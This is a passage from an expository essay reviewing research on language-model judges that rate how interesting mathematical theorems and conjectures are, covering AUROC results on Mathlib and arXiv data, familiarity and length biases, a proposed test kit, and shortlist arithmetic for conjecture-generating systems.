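The other advantage is that some features measure how predictable a statement is from the text before it in its file, and a newly generated conjecture has no such text. The figures in the third row are therefore probably too high for conjectures, so the case for the judge is somewhat stronger than it appears from the table.

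A rater could use the difficulty of finding a proof in place of the proof itself. Gangloff gave a proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. The model proved 8.2% of the selected theorems, 17.5% of unselected ones with statements of similar size, and 38.1% of theorems drawn at random. Selected theorems are clearly harder to prove, but difficulty alone gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56. It would be even less useful for rating open conjectures, because a prover may fail on a conjecture that is false.

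Conjectures also have no record of later use, but this matters less. Measures of how much other proofs rely on a theorem reached AUROCs of only 0.581 to 0.634, and adding them to the other features changed the results by at most 0.003.

### What the judge gains from a proof

The judge's gain of 0.03 to 0.05 from seeing proofs was measured on a smaller set of about 24,000 theorems. On that set, the judge and the formula compare as follows.

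| On the smaller set | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, shown statement and proof | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| Features of statement and proof | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |

The rise from 0.759 to 0.761 understates how much the proof helped, because the smaller set was harder. The same features scored 0.748 on it, down from 0.783. With equal information, the judge and the formula are about level on marked and named theorems, but the judge leads by 0.045 on the curated lists (interval 0.009 to 0.091). Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks.

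A larger model from another company, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rated the statements alone and reached 0.723, 0.829 and 0.804. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.895 with the smaller model's. So the results aren't specific to one model, but the models' agreement is not independent evidence that either is right, since they probably learned from much of the same text.

### Main results in research papers

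Most mathematicians write in ordinary mathematical language rather than Lean, so Gangloff collected 20,144 papers from arXiv, where mathematicians post their preprints. The papers dated from 2010 to 2018 and contained about 384,000 results. A result counted as selected if the authors stated it in the introduction, and the test compared it with other results from the same paper.

The judge's AUROC was 0.669, while statement features reached 0.529, barely above guessing. If a paper states 3 results in its introduction and 17 later on, there are 51 ways to pair an introduction result with a later one. An AUROC of 0.669 means ordering about 34 of those pairs correctly, compared with 25 or 26 by guessing.

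This comparison is harder than the one in Mathlib. In Mathlib, a main result is compared with every minor lemma in its subfield, but in a paper it is compared with other theorems and propositions that the authors also thought worth stating. The data for the features was also poor, because the files were often incomplete and informal proofs rarely spell out everything they rely on. Even so, proof features reached 0.626.

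For conjectures in ordinary language, the study's best evidence in favor of a model judge is the gap between the language model's score of 0.669 and the 0.529 from counting symbols and hypotheses. Counting is almost no help in identifying a paper's main result, while the model gets a fair amount from the same text. Memorization alone does not explain the model's score, since the model did no worse on papers posted after its release.

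Part of the gap may come from a preference for self-contained statements. Authors write an introduction for readers who haven't yet seen the paper's notation, so a theorem stated there tends to make sense on its own, while a lemma from the fourth section may refer to "the map defined above". A judge with this preference would do well on the test without being any better at recognizing interesting results. Rewriting all the results in the same self-contained style before rating them would show how much of the gap this preference explains.

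The extraction rules also picked up statements that papers label as conjectures, but Gangloff reports no separate result for them. A natural next step would be to test whether a judge can tell which conjectures authors put in their introductions, which would be much closer to the task of judging conjecture quality.

### Why definitions are harder

Mathlib files also list their main definitions, and Gangloff repeated the test on these. Of 43,306 definitions written by people, 2,735 were listed. The judge's AUROC was 0.549, so it did little better than guessing. Features available when someone writes a definition reached 0.609, and measures of later use reached 0.677.

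This reverses the pattern for theorems, where later use added nothing. The likely reason is that people value a definition for what it lets them state and prove, and most of that doesn't exist yet when the definition is new. The formula couldn't predict later use either. Gangloff tried to forecast which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the most used in the current version. Once the forecast accounted for how much people already used each definition, the definition's form added nothing.

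This matters for generators that invent concepts as well as conjectures, as AM and HR did. A conjecture about a new property of graphs may be elegant and surprising, but it has little value if the property leads to no further results. A model judge that rates such a conjecture is partly rating the definition of the property, and it rates definitions badly. Gangloff suggests keeping a new definition provisionally and judging it by the results it makes possible.

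### Predicting later lists and citations

A judge of conjectures has to recognize that a statement is interesting before anyone else has responded to it. To test something closer to this, Gangloff used Mathlib's edit history to recover the four curated lists as they stood on four dates. The task was to predict which unlisted theorems curators would add later.

| Lists as of | Theorems added later | Features | Judge |
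|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 90 | 0.831 | 0.889 |
| July 2024 | 104 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| January 2025 | 133 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| July 2025 | 46 | 0.802 | 0.845 |

These AUROCs look impressive, but they aren't comparable with the earlier figures because they come from comparing theorems across the whole library. The judge may have been trained on earlier versions of the lists, but not on the additions made in 2025 or later, after its release.

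The problem is that the curators' later additions that the judge ranked highest include Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were famous for decades before anyone wrote them in Lean. Predicting that a famous theorem will eventually join a list of famous theorems takes general knowledge of mathematics, and no such knowledge exists for a new conjecture.

Citations are a better test, because most results in ordinary papers never become famous. Gangloff searched later papers for sentences that cite a particular result, such as "Theorem 3.2 of [12]", and found 4,244 papers for which later papers had cited some of the results but not all. These 4,244 papers contained about 96,000 results, and later papers had cited 8.5% of them by number.

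| Predictor of later citation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Features of statement and proof | 0.569 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.591 |
| Whether the authors stated it in the introduction | 0.588 |
| Whether they called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma | 0.611 |
| Both of the authors' choices | 0.625 |

The judge did worse than a rule based only on whether the authors called a result a theorem or a lemma. It still helped when combined with the features, raising the authors' 0.625 to 0.650.

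Ambiguous numbering doesn't explain much of the model's poor performance. The paper files lacked the commands that set the numbering, so Gangloff had to work out which result a label such as "Theorem 3.2" referred to, but the outcome was nearly the same for 1,128 papers with unambiguous numbering. A better explanation is that citations are a poor record of interest. Many readers see only the introduction, and people cite a dull technical lemma whenever their proof needs it. The authors' choices also had an unfair advantage, because a result in the introduction is easier to find and cite.

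The judge's AUROC fell from at least 0.845 on the lists to 0.591 on citations. Its AUROC on new conjectures is unknown, but they have no more reputation than the results in an ordinary paper, so I would not expect it to be close to the AUROC on the lists.

### Selections or surveys

Gangloff prefers mathematicians' selections to surveys because the selections are real decisions and there are many of them. A survey that collected one rating for every theorem in the Mathlib test would take nearly 40,000 hours at ten minutes per theorem.

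The strongest part of the argument is that one set of weights works well for all three Mathlib records, even though the records have different flaws. Gangloff fitted these common weights to all three records and compared them with weights adjusted to each. On marked theorems, the common weights scored 0.758 and the adjusted weights 0.783. Guessing would score 0.5, so the common weights kept 91% (0.258/0.283) of the adjusted weights' gain over guessing. For the other two records they kept 98% and 99%. If fame, priority or teaching explained most of the selections, one set of weights would probably not work so well for all three.

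Agreement was weaker outside Mathlib. For Metamath, another library of computer-checked proofs, weights from Mathlib did almost as well as Metamath's own at predicting which theorems were on the list of a hundred (0.769 against 0.778). But the Mathlib weights ranked 1,317 results that have a name but aren't named after a person below other results on average, with an AUROC of 0.416. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which people name for convenience because they refer to them constantly, not because they find them interesting.

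Agreement among records also can't rule out a bias that all the selectors share. Gangloff acknowledges that they are trained mathematicians with a similar education. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, the sample of papers is mostly pure mathematics, and scientists who use mathematics are missing.

A survey provides ratings of brand-new conjectures and the reasons behind them, which greater scale cannot replace. Gangloff agrees that expert ratings of matched pairs would be a useful complement, partly because they could separate what authors value from how they like to present a paper.

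It seems sensible to choose a judge of conjectures by using selections as a quick first test and a panel as the deciding one. A model that can't pick out a paper's main results is unlikely to deserve a panel's time, but one that can might still be poor at rating conjectures. A small panel could also test monotone selection. If mathematicians rated 50 selected and 50 unselected theorems without seeing the theorems' names, and did not rate the selected ones higher, high AUROCs on selections would be very weak evidence that a model judges conjectures well.

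The two judges in these tests are far weaker at mathematics than the best models of December 2026, and the results don't show whether newer models would do better. Repeating the Mathlib tests with newer models would be risky, because they may have been trained on the labels Gangloff released. The test on research papers is easier to repeat fairly, since mathematicians post new papers, with new introductions, every day.

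## Testing whether a model judge prefers familiar statements

Most of the theorems in Gangloff's tests appear in textbooks and on web pages that the model judge probably learned from. The judge's good results could therefore come partly from recognizing the theorems instead of assessing them, and recognition would not help it judge a new conjecture. How much this matters depends on the kind of familiarity.

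### Memory, canon and wording

Familiarity could affect a model judge's ratings in three ways, each of which predicts different results. The statement may have appeared in the model's training data. The model may have learned that a theorem is well known without having memorized any particular sentence about it. Or it may give higher ratings to wording that resembles known mathematics, even in a statement that was not in its training data.

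| What the judge relies on | Papers posted after its training | A reworded copy of a theorem | A new conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the statement | accuracy falls | rating changes | no help |
| Knowledge of the canon | little change, because few results in ordinary papers are canonical | same rating, if the judge still recognizes the theorem | rating too low, however good the conjecture is |
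| Taste for familiar wording | little change | rating changes | rating depends on how conventional the conjecture sounds |

Memory is mainly a problem for testing, since it makes a judge look better than it is. The other two would distort the ratings of new conjectures.

### The lead on curated lists

When the judge could see proofs, it beat Gangloff's formula based on measured features on the curated lists but not on the other two records. Gangloff considered whether the judge was simply recalling famous theorems. In that case it should have beaten the formula by most on the landmark lists, had no advantage on the undergraduate curriculum, and also come out ahead on named theorems. Instead, it led by a similar amount on every list, between 0.046 and 0.061 in AUROC, and trailed the formula by 0.023 on named theorems (interval 0.007 to 0.042). Gangloff concludes that the judge knows which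 results mathematicians treat as canonical, a fact about the community that cannot be measured from a statement or proof.

The evidence from the curriculum is weaker than it looks. Textbooks state the intermediate value theorem far more often than Roth's theorem, so a model that remembered statements might do just as well on the curriculum as on the landmarks. The named theorems are a better test, but the formula was trained on that record, so it could beat even a judge that remembered every theorem. That lead would not carry over to new conjectures.

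Gangloff suggests that part of the lead may come from the theorems' history. Mathematicians value a theorem more if it settles a problem that was open for decades, and the judge may have learned which theorems did. That information is still useful for rating a new conjecture that would settle an old problem, but stating the connection in the prompt would be safer than relying on the model to identify it.

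### Papers the model could not have read

To test for memory directly, Gangloff collected papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge and the language models behind the formula were released. Of 3,150 papers, 1,418 had some results in the introduction and others elsewhere. As before, the task was to distinguish the introduction's results from the others using only their statements.

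| | Papers from 2010–2018, same categories | Papers posted after the models' release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.674 | 0.702 | +0.027 |
| Formula | 0.526 | 0.590 | +0.064 |

The judge did slightly better on the new papers, and the interval for the change (0.013 to 0.039) excludes zero. If it had succeeded by remembering papers, it should have done worse on the new ones.

These results don't rule out a small effect of memory. The formula improved even more than the judge, which Gangloff attributes to the older files often being incomplete, while the new ones were whole. The new papers were therefore probably an easier test, and the judge might have gained more than 0.027 if it had also been trained on them. But memory can't be the main source of the judge's success, because the judge reached 0.702 without it.

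The test does not measure whether the model prefers familiar wording. A paper from 2026 is new to the model, but most of its sentences follow the same conventions as sentences in papers from 2015.

### When familiar wording is a good sign

Surprisal measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the text has n tokens and the model gives each one the probability pᵢ in light of the tokens before it, then

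surprisal = −(1/n) Σ log₂ pᵢ.

Four tokens with probabilities ½, ¼, ½ and ¼ have an average surprisal of (1 + 2 + 1 + 2)/4, or 1.5 bits per token. Replacing the third token with an unusual term of probability 1/64 raises the average to 2.75. A single new word can therefore make a short statement score as much less familiar.

Gangloff hid the names of Mathlib theorems and measured the theorems' surprisal under two models. The table shows how often a theorem that mathematicians singled out had lower surprisal than one they did not.

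| Model used to measure surprisal | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | 51% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a proving model | 52% | 61% | 64% |

A judge that ranked statements only by how familiar their wording was would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on the lists and the names. Preferring familiar wording can therefore be accurate on past mathematics, and it will improve a judge's score on a test that uses these records.

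The listed theorems are probably easier to predict because they are famous. People have written out Fermat's little theorem thousands of times, so language models can predict its wording well. Length may also contribute, since the listed theorems tend to have longer statements and later tokens are usually easier to predict than earlier ones. Neither explanation implies that familiar wording made a theorem interesting.

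The marked theorems, which contributors choose without waiting for fame, support this reading. These choices show almost no preference for low surprisal. When Gangloff measured novelty by how much each theorem differs from the most similar earlier one, marked theorems were the more novel of the two in 55% of pairs, compared with 51% for listed and named theorems. New conjectures must also be judged without waiting for fame, so a judge that deducts points for strange wording would lose good ideas and gain almost no accuracy. It would mostly lose conjectures that need a new definition or connect fields with different vocabularies.

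Gangloff's judge reached 0.759 on the marked theorems, where wording alone gives about 0.51, so it must be using something besides wording. It could still penalize unfamiliar wording, though, and Gangloff does not report how closely its ratings follow surprisal. The nearest measurement comes from outside mathematics. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model judge compared pairs of answers written in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity, another way of expressing surprisal, at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

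### Picking the real theorem out of its variants

A generator often produces several versions of the same idea, all in equally familiar language. Gangloff tested whether a judge can find the version mathematicians kept. For each of 1,500 Mathlib theorems that mathematicians had singled out, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote eight variants, two of each of four types. The following examples apply the types to the radius bound that Graffiti once conjectured.

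| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Real theorem | In every connected graph, the radius is at most the independence number. |
| Specialization | In every tree, the radius is at most the independence number. |
| Weakening | In every connected graph, the radius is at most the independence number plus one. |
| Generalization | In every graph, the radius of each connected piece is at most the independence number of the whole graph. |
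| Trivial variant | In every connected graph, twice the radius is at most twice the independence number. |

The model wrote 21,486 variants. That is more than eight per theorem, presumably because it also wrote variants of an ordinary lemma that Gangloff had matched to each theorem. Lean checked them, and 13,420 compiled and were not just restatements of the original. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B tried eight times to prove each remaining variant, with the original theorem as a hint. It proved 6,238, including about half of the specializations and weakenings but only a quarter of the generalizations.

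This left 1,467 groups, each containing one real theorem and its proved variants, with a median of six statements per group. Every statement was true, so a judge could not succeed by spotting errors.

| How often the real theorem came first | All variants | Without trivial variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 26% |
| Model judge | 34% | 45% |
| Formula that also used the preceding text in the file | 55% | 62% |

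The judge did clearly better than chance, but it still preferred a variant to the real theorem in more than half of the groups. It did particularly badly with trivial variants. If the two columns cover the same groups, in about 11% of them the judge preferred the real theorem to every variant except a trivial one.

The formula's 62% is misleading because a file's author writes the text before a theorem to lead up to it, which makes the real theorem a more expected next statement than the variants. When Gangloff removed the measurements that depend on this text, the formula found the real theorem in 33% of all groups, about as often as the judge. Even the 33% seems to come from learning how the model builds variants. When Gangloff refitted the formula without the specializations and without counts of a statement's arguments, it preferred the real theorem to a specialization in only 16% of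 pairs.

The judge's own 45% is hard to interpret because two possible biases work in opposite directions. The real theorem is the only statement in its group that the judge could have read in Mathlib, which may have raised the figure. The judge was also the model that wrote the variants, so a preference for its own writing may have lowered it. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be good judgments, since a proved generalization can be more useful than the version in the library.

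The judge was better at distinguishing a real theorem from an unrelated lemma in the same file, doing so in 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance. It therefore seems more useful for identifying which topic matters than for choosing the best formulation.

### Asking for novelty

One could also ask a judge to reward novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* tests this on research questions in computer science, not mathematics. Language models reconstructed the research questions behind each of 746 published papers. Other models received the background papers and wrote five questions of their own. Two experts and two model judges then compared 50 pairs, each with a reconstructed question and GPT-5.5's best one, and said which was less obvious.

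| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The format also affected the ratings. On the full set, both model judges rated GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions together. This comparison favors GPT-5.5, because the best of its five questions is compared with just one from the authors. That advantage can't explain the disagreement in the table, though, since the experts saw the same pairs as the models.

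The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to one background paper. When the model judges rated narrowness directly, they called the authors' question broader in 82% and 90% of the pairs. The paper treats this as agreement with the experts, but the evidence is weak. The judges' narrowness ratings matched Expert 1's choices in 72% to 76% of pairs and Expert 2's in 46% to 50%. Always picking the authors' question would have matched the experts more often, in 78% and 56% of pairs.

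A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, its narrowness score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. Its originality score from the model judge also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90, apparently because the judge had been giving credit for specific detail. If the same happens with conjectures, a judge asked about novelty might reward an inequality for having three odd restrictions that nobody had combined before.

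Distance from earlier text cannot replace a judge either. By two automatic measures of similarity, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the models' questions were, yet the experts found the authors' questions less obvious.

### Order, length and self-preference

Judges can also have biases unrelated to a statement's meaning, such as favoring whichever item comes first, the longer text, or their own writing. Researchers have measured all of these in mathematics, but with proofs and solutions instead of bare statements.

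A model judge's choice between two options can depend on their order. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one correct proof and one incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85% of the time when the correct proof came first and 70% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 95% to 10%, so it was choosing the first proof almost regardless of content. GPT-4o tended to choose the second proof. Researchers can correct for this by presenting each pair in both orders and counting only the answers that agree. Claude Opus 4.5 got 60% of the pairs right in both orders, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Rating statements one at a time avoids the problem.

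The effect of length varies from model to model. Ulusan and colleagues included long, sophisticated-looking wrong proofs and others that differed from a correct proof by a single small edit. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained as a judge, chose the correct proof over the long wrong ones in only 2% of pairs, compared with 28% for the small edits. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the long proofs (60%) than on the small edits (46%). Outside mathematics, *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that suits one judge may not suit another. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found them even more sensitive to length than to order.

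As a result, a model judge can underrate short human writing. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, collected research-level problems with solutions by the mathematicians who set them, along with correct and incorrect solutions by models. GPT-OSS-120B rated the mathematician's correct solution above the average incorrect one in only 49% of cases. It rated the average of all the correct solutions, most of them written by models, above the average incorrect one in 81% of cases. Son and colleagues attribute this to style, because the mathematicians' solutions were often terse and relied on intuition. A list that mixes human and machine conjectures could have the same problem, which is another reason to rewrite them all in one style before the model judges them.

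*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as favoring one's own outputs over those of other models. This bias seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in health and coding tasks. In coding, it remained strong even among the texts most predictable to the judge, so familiar wording doesn't fully explain it.

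The evidence from mathematics is milder. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven models graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Several models were far too generous. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed 90% of the proofs, while the experts passed 68%. But the preference for proofs from the judge's own model family was negligible once the analysis accounted for the experts' grades. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models may be worse at checking their own solutions than others', which is a problem of accuracy rather than favoritism. A simple precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the generator.

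### A test kit

None of these studies tests a current model on bare conjectures, so anyone who plans to use a model as a judge has to test it. Five kinds of paired statements cover the main risks.

| Test item | Compare | With | A good judge gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy | In every connected graph, the radius is at most the independence number. | Every connected graph of radius r contains r vertices with no edges among them. | the same rating |
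| Renamed objects | the radius bound, with definitions | the same text, with invented names for "radius" and "independence number" | the same rating |
| Obscure true result | the Sylvester–Gallai theorem | If finitely many red and blue points do not all lie on one line, some line through at least two of them contains points of only one color. | a gap no larger than a panel's |
| Famous-sounding triviality | a serious theorem about the Riemann zeta function | If a zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, its complex conjugate is also a zero with real part ½. | a very low rating for the triviality |
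| False near-copy | the radius bound | In every connected graph, the diameter is at most the independence number. | a much lower rating for the copy |

Reworded copies must mean exactly what the original means, so a mathematician should check each one. Gonzalez and colleagues reworded textbook problems by hand to stop models from recognizing them.

**Renaming the objects** in a statement tests whether the judge reacts to vocabulary. New names seem to make a statement only slightly harder to understand. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), 18 models solved competition problems almost as well after the researchers renamed the variables. Rewriting the core of a problem lowered accuracy far more, with o3 falling from 51.5% to 38.6%. The study measured solving, not judging, and renaming whole concepts is a bigger change than renaming variables. Still, if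 a rating drops sharply even though the prompt includes the definitions, the cause is probably not confusion.

**Obscure true results**, paired with famous ones, test whether the judge favors well-known theorems. The colored-points statement above is the Motzkin–Rabin theorem, which is similar in character to Sylvester–Gallai but much less well known. The two results in each pair should be about equally difficult, so that difficulty can't explain a difference in the judge's ratings.

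**Famous-sounding trivialities** test whether a judge rates a statement highly just because its subject is prestigious. The zeta statement follows at once from the function's symmetry. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that a model judge had overrated. In 35 of them, a key claim rested mainly on a named result, without a derivation. This hints that famous names can raise a judge's ratings, but they give no matching count for wrong solutions that the judge rated correctly, so the names may not have caused the overrating.

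**False near-copies** test whether the judge's rating depends on a statement's exact content or only on its familiar outline. The claim in the table fails for a path with four vertices, which has independence number 2 and diameter 3, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two vertices. The counterexample should always be this easy to find, because a subtly false conjecture can still be very interesting, as the unit distance conjecture was, and a high rating for one would not show a fault in the judge.

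### Reading a gap between paired statements

Suppose a judge rates, on a scale from 0 to 10, six well-known theorems and a reworded copy of each, all in separate conversations. Each number in this invented example is the average of 20 answers.

| Theorem | Original | Reworded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
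| F | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The average gap across the six pairs is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard error is therefore 0.71/√6, or 0.29, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, so the judge does prefer the original wording. Asking each question 200 times instead of 20 would hardly narrow the interval, but adding more pairs would, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between theorems.

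The judge might prefer the original statements only because the new wording is clumsy, in which case people would mark the reworded versions down too. The researcher therefore has a human panel rate the same pairs, and repeats the test with theorems from papers posted after the model's release. A third set pairs landmark theorems with obscure ones.

| Pairs | Judge's gap | Panel's gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
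| Well-known theorems, original minus reworded | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Recent theorems, original minus reworded | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Landmark minus obscure theorem | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The judge can't have read the recent theorems, so the excess of 0.5 on them suggests a preference for familiar wording. Memory would account for only the remaining 0.1 on the well-known theorems, which is far too small to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. The largest excess, 2.0, comes from reputation. This may be an underestimate, because the mathematicians on the panel will also recognize the landmark theorems, and some of their own 1.0 may reflect respect for their fame.

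## Making a shortlist from a judge's scores

The simplest way to use a model judge is to have it score every conjecture once, then read the highest-scoring ones first. The judge filters a fixed list, and nobody trains the generator on its scores. The shortlist's usefulness depends on the judge's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of all generated statements that are worth keeping.

### Nine good conjectures in a hundred

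Suppose a generator returns 10,000 conjectures and 100 of them are worth keeping, a base rate of 1%. For comparison, Mathlib's contributors marked 1.35% of its theorems as main results. Suppose also that the judge has an AUROC of 0.76, about what Gangloff's judge reached on those marked theorems. Finally, assume that the scores of the good conjectures and those of the poor ones each follow a normal curve, with the same spread.

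1. Find how far apart the curves are. If good conjectures score d standard deviations higher on average, the AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Since Φ(0.706) = 0.76, d is 0.706 × √2, or almost exactly 1.
2. Find the cut-off that leaves 100 conjectures on the list. It lies 2.36 standard deviations above the average poor conjecture. About 0.92% of the poor conjectures and 8.7% of the good ones score higher than that.
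3. Count both groups. The list contains 0.92% of 9,900, or 91 poor conjectures, and 8.7% of 100, or 9 good ones.

This is a large improvement for the mathematician who reads the list. A random hundred statements would contain one good conjecture. At ten minutes per statement, finding a good one takes a little under two hours with the list and nearly 17 hours without it. But ten of every eleven statements on the list are still a waste of the reader's time, and someone who expects a list of the best conjectures may give up before reaching the third good one.

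The other 91 good conjectures are not on the list. They make up 0.92% of the unread statements, barely below the original 1%, so a conjecture's absence from the list is almost no evidence against it. A longer list includes more of them but takes more time to read.

| List | Statements to read | Good ones on the list | Good ones left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 9 | 91 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 38 | 62 |
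| Top half | 5,000 | 84 | 16 |

Raising the base rate of good conjectures before judging can help more than improving the judge. If automatic checks removed 9,000 of the poor conjectures and none of the good ones, the top 100 of the remaining 1,000 would contain 33 good ones. To get 33 in the top 100 of the original list, the judge would need an AUROC of about 0.92. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the checks, because they remove the statements that are easiest to reject, and the judge would probably do worse on the rest.

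The assumption of equal spread matters a lot at the top of a ranking. If the AUROC stays at 0.76 but the good conjectures' scores spread 30% more widely than the others', the top 100 contains 17 good ones. With 30% less spread, it contains 2. The AUROC averages over the whole list, while a reader with a shortlist sees only the top. Gangloff points out a real case in Gu and Krenn's study of research ideas, where the small trained network had a slightly lower AUROC than GPT-4o but was more precise at the top of its ranking. Anyone who plans to read only the top of a list should therefore measure how many good statements are there rather than infer it from an AUROC.

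### Critics in current conjecture systems

Many systems filter conjectures with critics, language models that accept a statement, reject it or send it back for repair. In an early example, Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo (*Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, 2024) had models propose conjectures about the solubilizer, a fairly recent construction in group theory, and then look for counterexamples. They call the results original but "not groundbreaking", which is about what one would expect from a filter that tests only for truth.

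*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding process, in which an explorer model develops each conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it, and critics examine the conjecture and the arguments.

| Critic | What it has to find out | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical critic | whether the weakest claim survives a first derivation and a small or extreme example | false or badly defined proposals |
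| Research critic | what the proposal adds to the closest known result and its routine consequences | restatements, direct corollaries, superficial changes of parameters |
| Mechanism critic | whether a partial argument is correct and relevant | circular or inapplicable arguments |
| Final challenger | whether a proof and a refutation would each be valuable, and what exactly remains difficult | routine tasks and open-ended research programs |

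Two details of the design deal with known weaknesses of model judges. A program downgrades the mathematical critic's approval of a proposal unless the reply contains a specific example and an explicit calculation. The final challenger never sees the partial arguments, so a plausible route to a proof can't make up for a dull statement.

The critics also use a rubric that sets a minimum for each of five criteria, including correctness, value and difficulty, so a conjecture that fails one can't make up for it on another. This keeps out flawed conjectures but can remove many good ones. If each of five independent tests passed 80% of the good conjectures, only about 33% would pass all five (0.8⁵). Real tests overlap, so the loss would be smaller. MECA also sets aside any conjecture that its own models appear to have settled, because it is meant to find open problems. The bipartite bound from the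 opening examples, which Pastorek proved in a few lines, would probably not be shortlisted.

Long and colleagues gave 100 conjectures that the critics had accepted to QED, an automated system for proving research-level mathematics, with five hours for each. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Ten of the unresolved conjectures had a fault in the statement, such as a missing assumption or an ambiguity, while the other 44 were held up by the mathematics itself. The critics therefore seem good at accepting precise statements that someone can work on. But QED's results don't show whether the conjectures are interesting, since a dull statement can be as easy or as hard to prove as an interesting one. The test also included only accepted conjectures, so it can't show how many good ones the critics rejected.

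A second experiment comes closer to human judgment because it compares MECA's conjectures with theorems that mathematicians chose to publish. For each of 20 papers published after 2023, MECA received notes on seven earlier papers and tried to conjecture the new paper's main result. GPT-5.5 scored MECA's best attempts at 69 out of 100 on average, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted, criticized and revised. This suggests that MECA's full process gets closer to the published theorems than the simpler system does, but neither experiment includes ratings by mathematicians.

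*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) presents a system that moves the central idea of a classical problem to a new setting. The paper's example starts from the Jacobian conjecture, which states that a polynomial map that is invertible near every point is invertible as a whole. For neural networks with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of N units, the system produced a similar conjecture that if the network's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches volume near a point, is positive everywhere, then no two inputs give the same output. With help from GPT-5.5-pro and DeepSeek-V4-pro, the system found proofs for N = n + 1. The case N = n is easy, and larger N remains open.

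This is a reasonable conjecture, but it isn't evidence of how well a filter works. Chen and Jiang don't report the critic's instructions, any opinions from outside mathematicians, or how many conjectures were discarded. Without that number, we can't tell how selective the filter was.

*Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, which describes their earlier system, does give the evaluator's full instructions. The evaluator checks that a problem is at research level, logically sound and not already solved. It also looks for deep insight, links between fields and "extreme simplicity", with the Riemann hypothesis, the Atiyah–Singer theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples. If it finds a fault, the generator revises the problem, and this repeats until the evaluator accepts it. The evaluator also reads the generator's explanation of why the problem is good, which could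 influence its judgement.

People did check these problems, but the paper doesn't identify them or report what share of the 665 they thought worthwhile. One of the two problems it prints as good examples has a flaw that the evaluator should have caught. It asks which exotic spheres, which match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, can be the "soul", or compact core, of certain spaces with nonnegative curvature. Its last sentence gives an "equivalent" version, which asks whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of any such space and how few extra dimensions that takes. That version has a known answer. Gromoll and Meyer constructed an exotic sphere with nonnegative curvature in 1974, and the product of that sphere with a straight line is such a space, with one extra dimension. The more detailed version, about which twisted products are possible, is harder, so the two are not equivalent.

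### Adding measurements to the judge's score

A judge's score can be combined with measurements that a program takes from the statement. Gangloff did this with logistic regression, which finds the weights w that best predict mathematicians' selections in

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that mathematicians single out the theorem, x₁ is the judge's score, the other x's are measured features, and b is a constant.

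| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Both | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

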